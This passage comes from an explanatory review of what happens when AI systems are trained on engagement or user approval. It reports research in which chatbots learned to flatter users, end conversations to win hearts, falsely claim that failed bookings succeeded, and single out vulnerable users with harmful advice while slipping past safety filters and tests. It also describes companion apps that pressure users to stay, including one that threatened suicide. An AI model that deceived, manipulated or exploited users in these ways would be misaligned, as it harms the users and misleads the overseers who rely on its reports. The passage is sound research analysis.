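Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead satisfied the preferences it had induced in users but served their original preferences worst. The penalty reversed this, as expected, because the training rewarded the scores in all three columns. It also reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper calls this reduction slight, but it would matter to a company paid by the click.

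The estimates were also too high for the recommender that most needed checking. When the researchers trained an unpenalised recommender on their learned model of users, the model estimated its total score at 7.17, but its true score was 3.36. The model still ranked the penalised recommender higher, which may be enough for choosing between two designs but not for deciding whether either is safe.

In the dinner example, the agent's choice depends heavily on the weights and the baseline. If the only penalty uses the user's initial preferences, ten deliveries score $8.0+5.0\nu_1$ and ten cooked dinners score $6.0+6.0\nu_1$, so cooking wins only when $\nu_1$ is above 2. The random baseline also favours delivery, because an assistant that tossed a coin each evening would propose about five deliveries and give her a taste for them. By the preferences she would then have, ten deliveries are worth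 about 7.1 and ten cooked dinners 6.0. An agent that gave all three terms equal weight would still steer her towards delivery, which would score 20.1 against 18.0 for cooking.

### The same numbers with a different story

The same numbers could describe a user's evenings, with television in place of cooking and a run in place of delivery. She accepts television with probability 0.6 and a run with probability 0.5, but each proposed run raises the probability that she accepts the next one by 0.1, up to 0.9, as she gets fitter and begins to enjoy running. Every calculation gives the same answer as in the dinner example, yet most people would welcome this change. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where changing the story but not the mathematics can make objectionable influence seem desirable. To treat the two cases differently, a standard therefore needs information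 that the acceptance probabilities don't contain.

| Standard | Learning to prefer delivery | Learning to enjoy running |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Bad | Bad |
| Final preferences | Good | Good |
| Preferences endorsed on reflection | Probably bad, if she cares about cooking or the cost | Probably good |
| Change the user consented to | Bad, unless she asked for it | Good, if she asked for help to enjoy exercise |

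We can't use either a user's initial preferences or their final ones to distinguish acceptable changes in preference from unacceptable ones. An agent that had to satisfy the initial preferences would never help anyone acquire a new taste, and one that only had to satisfy the final preferences could justify any change that left the user satisfied.

We can tell them apart by asking what the user would want if she were well informed and had thought it over. She might conclude that she had drifted into ordering food she can't afford, but that she is glad to have taken up running. In Carroll and colleagues' scheme, this is a privileged reward. Nobody can observe these considered preferences, so the agent has to estimate them, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that it can't do this from behaviour alone. If it discusses them with her instead, it may influence what she concludes.

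Consent is easier to check because it leaves a record. A user who says "help me learn to like running" has stated a goal about her own preferences, so the assistant can propose runs even though she will often refuse them at first. By the same standard, the deliveries could be acceptable if a new parent asked for help to stop feeling guilty about not cooking.

But consent can conflict with later wishes. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. Obeying would defeat the purpose of her earlier request, but refusing would overrule what she is asking for now. Carroll and colleagues' model can't directly represent people's wishes about how their own preferences should change, and they suggest adding such wishes to capture autonomy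 better.

Consent also works badly for tastes a person can't yet imagine. Someone who has never run for pleasure can agree to try it for a month, but she can't know how it will change her tastes. An assistant could ask for permission in stages, first for a few runs and then again before proposing more. After the second delivery, the dinner assistant could tell the user that it is about to propose more and ask whether she wants that. She accepts delivery with probability 0.7 at that point, so her answer already reflects some of the assistant's influence, but less than it would after ten evenings.

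## What goes wrong when the agent learns from engagement instead of stated goals?

An agent can learn to pursue something other than what its user wants, even if it never changes what the user wants, because its developer has to choose which reactions to reward. One option is approval, a favourable reaction to one response, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. Another is engagement, which is how much and how often a person uses the product, measured by messages, time spent or return visits. The developer can also reward completion of the stated goal, or later satisfaction, which is how the user judges the result after living with it for a while.

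Suppose that at three o'clock the project manager asks her assistant to help her finish a client report by six. The assistant could behave in several ways:

| What the assistant does | Approval | Engagement | Finished by six? | Satisfied a week later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the report at half past five and tells her in one dry line | No reaction | 5 messages | Yes | Yes |
| Sends a warm pep talk and says goodbye | Heart | 2 messages | No | No |
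| Keeps suggesting interesting charts until eight | Heart | 40 messages | No | No |
| Finishes on time by not checking the figures, and the client finds an error | Heart | 5 messages | Yes | No |

For any two of these targets, an agent can meet one and miss the other. The pep talk wins her approval, but she engages with it little, misses the deadline and ends up dissatisfied. The charts keep her engaged but make her miss the deadline and leave her less satisfied later. The unchecked report meets her stated goal, but she regrets it the following week.

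Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, describe a similar gap between accepting a suggestion and benefiting from it. A person follows a recommendation to a popular restaurant across town, sits in traffic, and wishes they had gone to a nearby café. One of their remedies is to recommend an outing only if the probability that its benefit outweighs the burden of getting there exceeds a threshold. Suppose the restaurant's benefit averages 6 points and the journey's burden averages 5, and the difference between them is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The trip is then worthwhile with probability 69%, so a system with a threshold of 80% would not suggest it, however likely the person was to accept. They tested their approach on simulated travellers.

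### Rewarding a longer conversation

Some developers have openly optimised for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research did this for its companion app. In the simplest version, the company trained a reward model to predict whether the user would reply to a response, so the last response in a conversation counted as unengaging. The chatbot then wrote several candidate responses at each turn, such as four, and sent the one with the highest score.

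In A/B tests, this approach lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised retention, the share of users who came back, by more than 30%. Irvine and colleagues reason that people talk longer to a chatbot they find captivating, which is a fair starting assumption for an app people open for entertainment.

The same labels would often be backwards for an assistant meant to complete tasks. If the manager receives her finished report and closes the window, the system labels the response that completed the task as unengaging. If the assistant adds "Shall I compare this with last year?", the response counts as engaging if she replies at all, even to say no. The judge in OpenClaw-RL instead gives a response +1 when the user moves on to something else.

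### Two selves, one user

Users can spend more time on a product while becoming worse off, even if the developer only wants to make them happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains this with a model in which each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. It compares the user to a party guest who keeps eating potato chips while hoping that the host won't refill the bowl. A host who judges only by how fast the chips disappear will refill the bowl.

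In the model, the user consumes one item after another, such as posts or videos. Four quantities determine what happens:

- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- $W$ is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do in that time.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- $p$ is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then goes straight to the next item. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

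The first phase of a session lasts until the reflective self has had enough. Since this happens with probability $1-q$ after each item, the phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of $\bar v-W$. The impulsive self may then keep the user there. The chance of at least one extra item is $p$, the chance of at least two is $p^2$, and so on, which adds up to an average of $p/(1-p)$ extra items. Each of these costs the user $W$ and gives nothing back. The expected session length $T$ and net benefit $S$ are therefore

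$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

A higher $p$ lengthens the session and reduces the benefit. If the expected benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, so session length and benefit are both zero. The table uses $\bar v=2$ and $W=1$.

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
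| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the reflective self's interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these changes double the session from five items to ten, but one doubles the user's benefit while the other eliminates it. A developer who sees only session length can't tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a developer can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit. Engagement rises for a long time before that point, but if moreishness goes slightly past it, the user quits.

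Moreish content can also be more valuable. If $\bar v$ in the example equals $2+p$, the benefit first rises with moreishness, from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 when sessions average 6.2 items, then falls to zero as sessions grow to about 14.5 items. Higher engagement therefore indicates greater benefit only until sessions average 6.2 items.

Padding can mislead a developer who measures engagement, even when the user never acts on impulse. After subtracting 1 point per message, two messages worth 6 points each give a net benefit of 10, while ten messages worth 1.5 each produce more engagement but a net benefit of only 5. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough, and an assistant that spreads an answer over ten messages does much the same.

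In the model, maximising engagement is safe when two conditions hold: no content is very moreish, and all of it has roughly the same value. Suppose $p$ never exceeds 0.05, all average values lie within 0.05 of 2, and the best content gives ten-item sessions with a benefit of about 10. By Kleinberg and colleagues' bound, maximising engagement then reduces the user's benefit by at most about 1.1 points. An assistant probably fails the second condition, because one message may deliver a finished report and the next only ask a question.

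The result assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann consider normative assumptions of this kind unavoidable, but a user who enjoyed an unplanned evening of videos might reject this one.

### What Twitter's ranking showed people

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether people want what an engagement-based ranking selects. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now called X. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. Comparing the two sets helps separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of people's choices of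 whom to follow.

The table shows how the engagement-based selection differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
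| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site. But users only slightly preferred its selection overall, and for political tweets they preferred those they would have seen in chronological order. The extra time therefore seems poor evidence of what they wanted to see, at least in politics.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a ranking based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of their set of roughly twenty. This selection contained less anger and political hostility than the engagement-based one, and it made readers happier.

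Almost all of the method's reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The method also showed fewer tweets from political opponents. People who choose what they see may therefore end up with a more comfortable feed that is no fairer to the other side. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility sharply without showing readers more tweets from their own side.

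These results cover reactions to single tweets at one point in time. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on polarisation over periods of up to three months. The simulated ranking also drew on only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta rewarded a model for user approval, measured by the hearts that people could give its chatbot's messages by pressing and holding them. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart. The team built a set of one million examples, 10% of which had hearts, and used it to train a reward model that predicts the probability of a heart.

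A second reward model scored helpfulness and a third scored safety, both based on the judgements of trained annotators. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. For each prompt, the system generated four answers and used the selected one to update the chatbot's weights. Han and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in how much hearts counted, then compared them on at least a million real prompts each.

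| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart as they were leaving, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned this association, and the chatbot exploited it. In one case, the chatbot answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye at every turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

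The model therefore got more hearts partly by ending conversations. Chai's reward would have discouraged this, because a farewell can earn approval while reducing engagement.

However, goodbyes probably account for only a small part of the increase. A million baseline responses would receive about 1,000 hearts, and a million aggressive ones about 1,280. About 20,800 more of the aggressive responses would contain the word "bye". If each of these is twice as likely as average to receive a heart, they add about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Friendly endings without the word "bye" would add more, but Han and colleagues found that the most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A bubbly tone may be welcome there, but it is of little use to the manager.

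The company chose hearts because they correlated with retention. If the share of a user's first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. People who already like a chatbot are probably more likely both to give hearts and to return, so this doesn't show that getting more hearts brings people back. Even if it did, the aggressive version raised the overall heart rate by only 0.028 percentage points, which at the same ratio would increase the odds of retention by about 0.02%.

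The reward model predicted hearts very well across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the change in hearts from real users. But predicting approval accurately does not prevent problems when approval is the wrong target. Rewarding approval can also teach flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

### Wanting more while liking it less

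Reactions to a single conversation can also differ from what people think after a month. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The more relationship-seeking versions joked, simulated emotions and showed interest in the user.

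In the first session, people rated the warmer versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. People never found the warmer versions noticeably more helpful, and using them for a month did not measurably improve emotional or social health. Yet the warmer versions left people sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future.

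Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more shows this pattern. The study set how often people talked to the chatbot, so it measured how much they wanted to continue, not how much they would have chosen to use it. Still, the results suggest that a developer who trains on first impressions will overestimate how much people enjoy a warm chatbot in the long run.

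Training on conversation length could favour the same manner for a different reason. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that messages expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience predicted that it would last over 50% longer. These correlations may not be causal, since people already attached to a chatbot would have long conversations anyway. But a reward model trained to predict length can learn them whatever their cause.

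Companion apps already contain many features that keep people using them. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular apps and found substantial "dark patterns", designs that benefit the company at the user's expense, in all of them. Whenever a user closes a chat in HiWaifu, for instance, a pop-up suggests chatting with similar characters. Linky has daily tasks and slot-machine games. Because people designed these features, the features are evidence of a company's aims but not of what a model has learned.

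What an agent says can also pressure users to stay. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The study is too small to show how common this is, and it can't show whether the behaviour came from training on engagement, the developers' instructions or romantic fiction in the model's training data.

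General assistants vary widely in how often they show undesirable social behaviour. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for nine kinds, including "engagement hooks", which prolong a conversation beyond what the user asked for. Grok-3 failed 67.3% of checks, but Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, failed only 13.8%. GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%. These figures cover all nine behaviours, not just engagement hooks. The rates in ordinary use are probably lower, because the test messages were chosen for having provoked violations in older models. Grok's improvement suggests that developers can reduce such behaviour quickly.

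AI companies also have commercial reasons to keep people using their products. According to a December 2025 Gizmodo article citing the New York Times, OpenAI executives had set a goal of increasing ChatGPT's daily active users by 5% by the end of that year. A target like this can influence which version of a model a company releases, even if the company doesn't train its models on engagement.

### The case for behavioural signals

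Stated goals are also imperfect, because users can't write down everything they want. The manager didn't ask the assistant to check the figures, but if she has corrected them in every earlier report, the assistant can infer that she wants them checked.

Asking users more often is hard. Kleinberg and colleagues note that satisfaction surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than observing users does. Chai asked for a rating on only 5% of responses, and users could ignore the request.

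Because people can also misjudge or misreport their own experience, Kirk and colleagues added a behavioural test in which participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study. After a month of use, 44% did so. On average, they rated their sadness when conversations ended at 65.6 out of 100, compared with 35.9 for the others. The behaviour supported what people said, and it was harder to fake than a rating because it took extra time.

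Some kinds of behaviour are also much better evidence of users' values than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the personal values reported by 715 American users of X with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match the users' values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts that X's algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to conflict with them (correlation −0.15). Users thought the algorithm matched their values better than it did, which is another reason not to rely on self-reports alone.

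Likes and reposts correlated with people's stated values at between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was only 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats, perhaps because people often reply to argue. According to code that X published in 2023, its ranking gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The analysis of individual behaviour included only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, so the figure for replies is uncertain. Epstein and colleagues also haven't shown that replies cause the mismatch. If they do, X could reduce it by changing the weights while still using behavioural data.

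A small survey can help a developer decide which user behaviour to rely on as a signal. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether people report more benefit after longer sessions. If they do, the developer has some reason to use session length, which can be measured for every user. The maker of the manager's assistant could ask one user in a hundred the next morning whether they had finished on time and were happy with the result, then test which recorded signals predict the answers. Messages sent after the deadline would probably predict negative answers.

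## Can rewarding users' approval teach a model to flatter and deceive?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but OpenAI made other changes at the same time, so the reward may not have been the only cause. In a 2024 experiment, researchers controlled the rewards and trained a small model on ratings from simulated users. That model learned to lie as well as flatter.

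### What changed in GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on many rewards at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, such as new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because these are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

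OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. For example, suppose that under the old rewards, an honest answer about a poor business plan scores 0.20 points more than a flattering one, and that each of three changes cuts this lead by 0.08. Training still favours the honest answer after one change, when its lead is 0.12, and after two, when it is 0.04. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.04. Testing each change alone would not reveal this problem, though removing any one of them would fix it.

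OpenAI thought the thumbs reward had probably amplified the shift, since user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. But it did not report comparing the update with and without that reward. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Two other accounts give user feedback a larger role. A few days earlier, OpenAI had said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that OpenAI's teams identified a single cause, which was that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The teams may have had internal evidence for this, but the article doesn't describe any.

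The new reward may not have been the whole cause. According to the same article, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the March update was one of them. If the additional thumbs reward was new in April, something else must have made the March version flatter people. That could have been an earlier use of approval, because OpenAI said in its first statement that it normally uses thumbs ratings to teach its models.

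### Why the tests looked good

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but no test in the release process specifically measured sycophancy.

The company also ran A/B tests with a small number of users, comparing thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people used each version. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the winning version, called HH inside the company, and were more likely to come back to it daily. These measures were a poor check on a model trained partly on approval, because if training teaches a model to please the people who rate it, the model will also please the people who rate it in the test.

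The only warning came from people who talked to the model at length. OpenAI says that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. However, three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. In both accounts, managers gave more weight to the good test results, a decision OpenAI later called wrong.

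OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

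Users in the A/B test liked the model, but a few days later vocal users mocked it. One possible reason is that each rating covers only one conversation. A person may believe ChatGPT when it calls their idea brilliant, until they see on social media that it has said the same about other people's ideas.

### An experiment with simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a model learns mainly from approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each of many rounds, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model, playing the user, rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down,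 trained the model on both, and used the updated version in the next round.

They used four settings, with about 130,000 different opening situations in all.

| Setting | What tended to earn a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful habit the user wanted to continue | To encourage the habit |
| Bookings | Not mentioning a software error the user couldn't see | To say that the booking had succeeded, talk the user out of it, or carry on as if nothing had gone wrong |
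| Advice on risky acts | A good experience after the user took the risk | To leave out the dangers, so that more users took the risk |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy-style conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was considering taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and suggested how to avoid discovery. Before training, the model had behaved well in almost all such conversations, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few training cycles. In conversations about politics, the model was already sycophantic before training and became more so.

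The booking results are the clearest case of deception because the model told the user that the booking had succeeded even though the error message was in the text it was working from. By contrast, a model that praises a bad business plan may just be bad at evaluating business plans.

The researchers also asked a model trained on therapy-style conversations to write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, it reasoned that a man who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier needed a small dose to keep his job. Williams and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", but warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its answers.

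### Singling out vulnerable users

Most people seeking therapy would not reward encouragement to keep gambling, so the researchers divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. The model saw notes describing some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. Only the gullible or dependent users gave good ratings for encouraging a harmful habit. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

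Suppose encouragement earns 1 from a vulnerable user and −1 from anyone else, while caution earns 0 from a vulnerable user and 1 from anyone else. With 2% of users vulnerable, the average rewards are:

| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | −0.96 |
| Caution everyone | 0.98 |
| Encourage only vulnerable users | 1.00 |

A developer watching the average would see it rise from 0.98 to 1.00 and have no reason to worry, but each vulnerable user would go from getting sound advice to getting harmful advice every time.

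To behave this way, the model has to identify vulnerable users. With these rewards, encouragement increases the expected reward only when the probability that a user is vulnerable exceeds two thirds. By Bayes' rule, a model that starts from a probability of 2% needs a cue more than 98 times as common among vulnerable users as among others to pass that threshold. The notes in the experiment may well have provided that strong a cue, but a few ordinary messages rarely would. An assistant with a long memory of its user is more likely to have one.

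The model can also learn to target vulnerable users from a cue unrelated to vulnerability. In a follow-up test with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described vulnerable users as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful at first. In another test, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

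The researchers point out that a model has less opportunity to do this with paid annotators. It usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most annotators share.

### Safeguards that backfired

The researchers first tried to prevent the harm by adding examples from two existing safety datasets to each round of training. This helped little, even when those examples made up 75% of the data.

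They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm score with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming false success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The researchers had given the filter the error messages and instructions that hiding an error counts as deception, yet it still missed many of these replies. A traveller will eventually discover that a booking doesn't exist, but may never realise that the assistant's question about the weather was hiding an error.

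In therapy-style conversations and politics, the filter failed in a different way. It removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

Public tests would have missed much of the damage. After training, the models' scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity often hardly changed, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the model still encouraged harmful habits in the therapy setting.

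### How realistic was the experiment?

Some of the rewards were artificial. The booking software consistently failed, and in the advice setting, users who took a harmful risk went on to have a good experience. Williams and colleagues acknowledge both points but say they were testing whether such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. They also argue that real people give ratings like these because they enjoy validation, rate an answer before its consequences arrive, and can't see everything the assistant does. The 2% result means that only a few users need to give such ratings for the behaviour to emerge.

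The researchers didn't use real people because repeatedly releasing the model and collecting new ratings would have been very costly, and possibly unethical in settings like these. They cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who judged their answers to factual and coding questions.

These replies address the objection that most users are not so easily exploited, but not the difference between a model trained on approval alone and one like GPT-4o, which is also trained on many other rewards that discourage flattery. The researchers' safety data provided some opposing pressure and had little effect, but an accuracy reward applied to every answer might have more.

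Llama-3-8B-Instruct is also small and now old. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, examined size more closely by training eleven models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in modified versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings. They measured how much more harmfully a model treated the vulnerable half of the simulated users than the other half.

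In the therapy setting, larger models exploited vulnerable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. In the other settings, they exploited them more (0.81 for advice and 0.72 for politics). When the researchers told the models in the advice setting that they were therapists, larger models were no longer more harmful. To reproduce the therapy result, the researchers also had to remove differences in how the two groups wrote. Larger models seem better both at responding to an explicit reason for caution and at detecting a user who wants validation.

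Safety training did offer some protection. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it exploited vulnerable therapy users about as much as the smallest chat models did. But a model's initial behaviour poorly predicted what it would learn. One 4-billion-parameter model treated both groups alike at first, but by the end it was more harmful than two smaller models from the same family.

How a developer selects training examples may also matter. Williams and colleagues picked the most extreme conversations from a large pool, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if it earned a high rating. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, which limits the model to learning from replies it already gives fairly often. They suggest this difference may partly explain why earlier studies disagree about the effect of size. A popular product collects so many ratings that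 even rare replies will appear among them. Composer learned to exploit its rewards while training on real users.

The models in this study could score well through good behaviour as well as harmful encouragement. In the therapy and advice settings, for example, a model could raise its rating by asking the user a question. But another language model simulated the ratings, and none of the eleven models is close in size or ability to those that companies now release.

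### What real ratings reward

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of Anthropic's Claude. They used an automated system to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions and flag those that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Examples include Claude confirming a user's belief in a conspiracy against them, or writing a complete script for a break-up. Users gave the flagged interactions a thumbs-up more often than average.

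The pattern changed when a conversation contained signs of actual harm. Users who had acted on the assistant's advice in a way that didn't reflect their own values, and often regretted it, gave a thumbs-up much less often than average. But users who had come to hold false beliefs still gave one more often than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

These are correlations, and the researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. People who bring a painful personal problem to a chatbot may rate it generously whatever it says.

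Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had it choose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written to invite harmful deference. Its choices were about as harmful as the average answer. So a reward model of this kind doesn't turn users' ratings into strong pressure towards harm, but it doesn't reduce the harm much either.

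Ratings also depend on who gives them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a slight preference for validating answers overall, but a much stronger one in some data from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two answers. When users there made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values, with annotators from five countries, the less agreeable answer won 2.3 points more often. Product users are probably more like the Chatbot Arena voters, since they too judge answers to their own questions.

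### Flattery that was already there

Rewarding users' approval can increase sycophancy that a model already has. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models. After the models had learned to follow instructions, but before any training on preferences, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they would be afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

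*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of behaviour. If the user adds "I think the answer is B" to a question, even a model trained only to predict text shifts towards B. If the user instead objects after the model answers, without giving a reason, such models mostly keep their answer, while every model with later training gives way more often. Yang and colleagues found that models without later training also gave way readily, but their test was harder because the simulated users argued back in four increasingly forceful steps.

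Both studies used models trained on fixed datasets, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a live product. Their results fit OpenAI's account that another reward had been limiting sycophancy. If a model already tends to agree with people, a modest reward for approval, or a weaker penalty for flattery, may be enough to bring that tendency out.

### What companies test now

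After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o. Agreement is still common. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a standard chatbot agreed with participants more often than it disagreed in each of the 30 tasks.

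Some tests now measure how models affect people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends results published with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India. The researchers measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and decisions changed.

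Tests like these are more likely to catch a model that flatters everyone than one that targets a minority of users. If a model behaves badly with 2% of users, a test of 500 randomly chosen conversations will contain about ten bad ones, and an automated judge could easily make that many mistakes. Testers would have to look specifically at vulnerable users, and would need to know how the model identifies them.

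### The missing comparison

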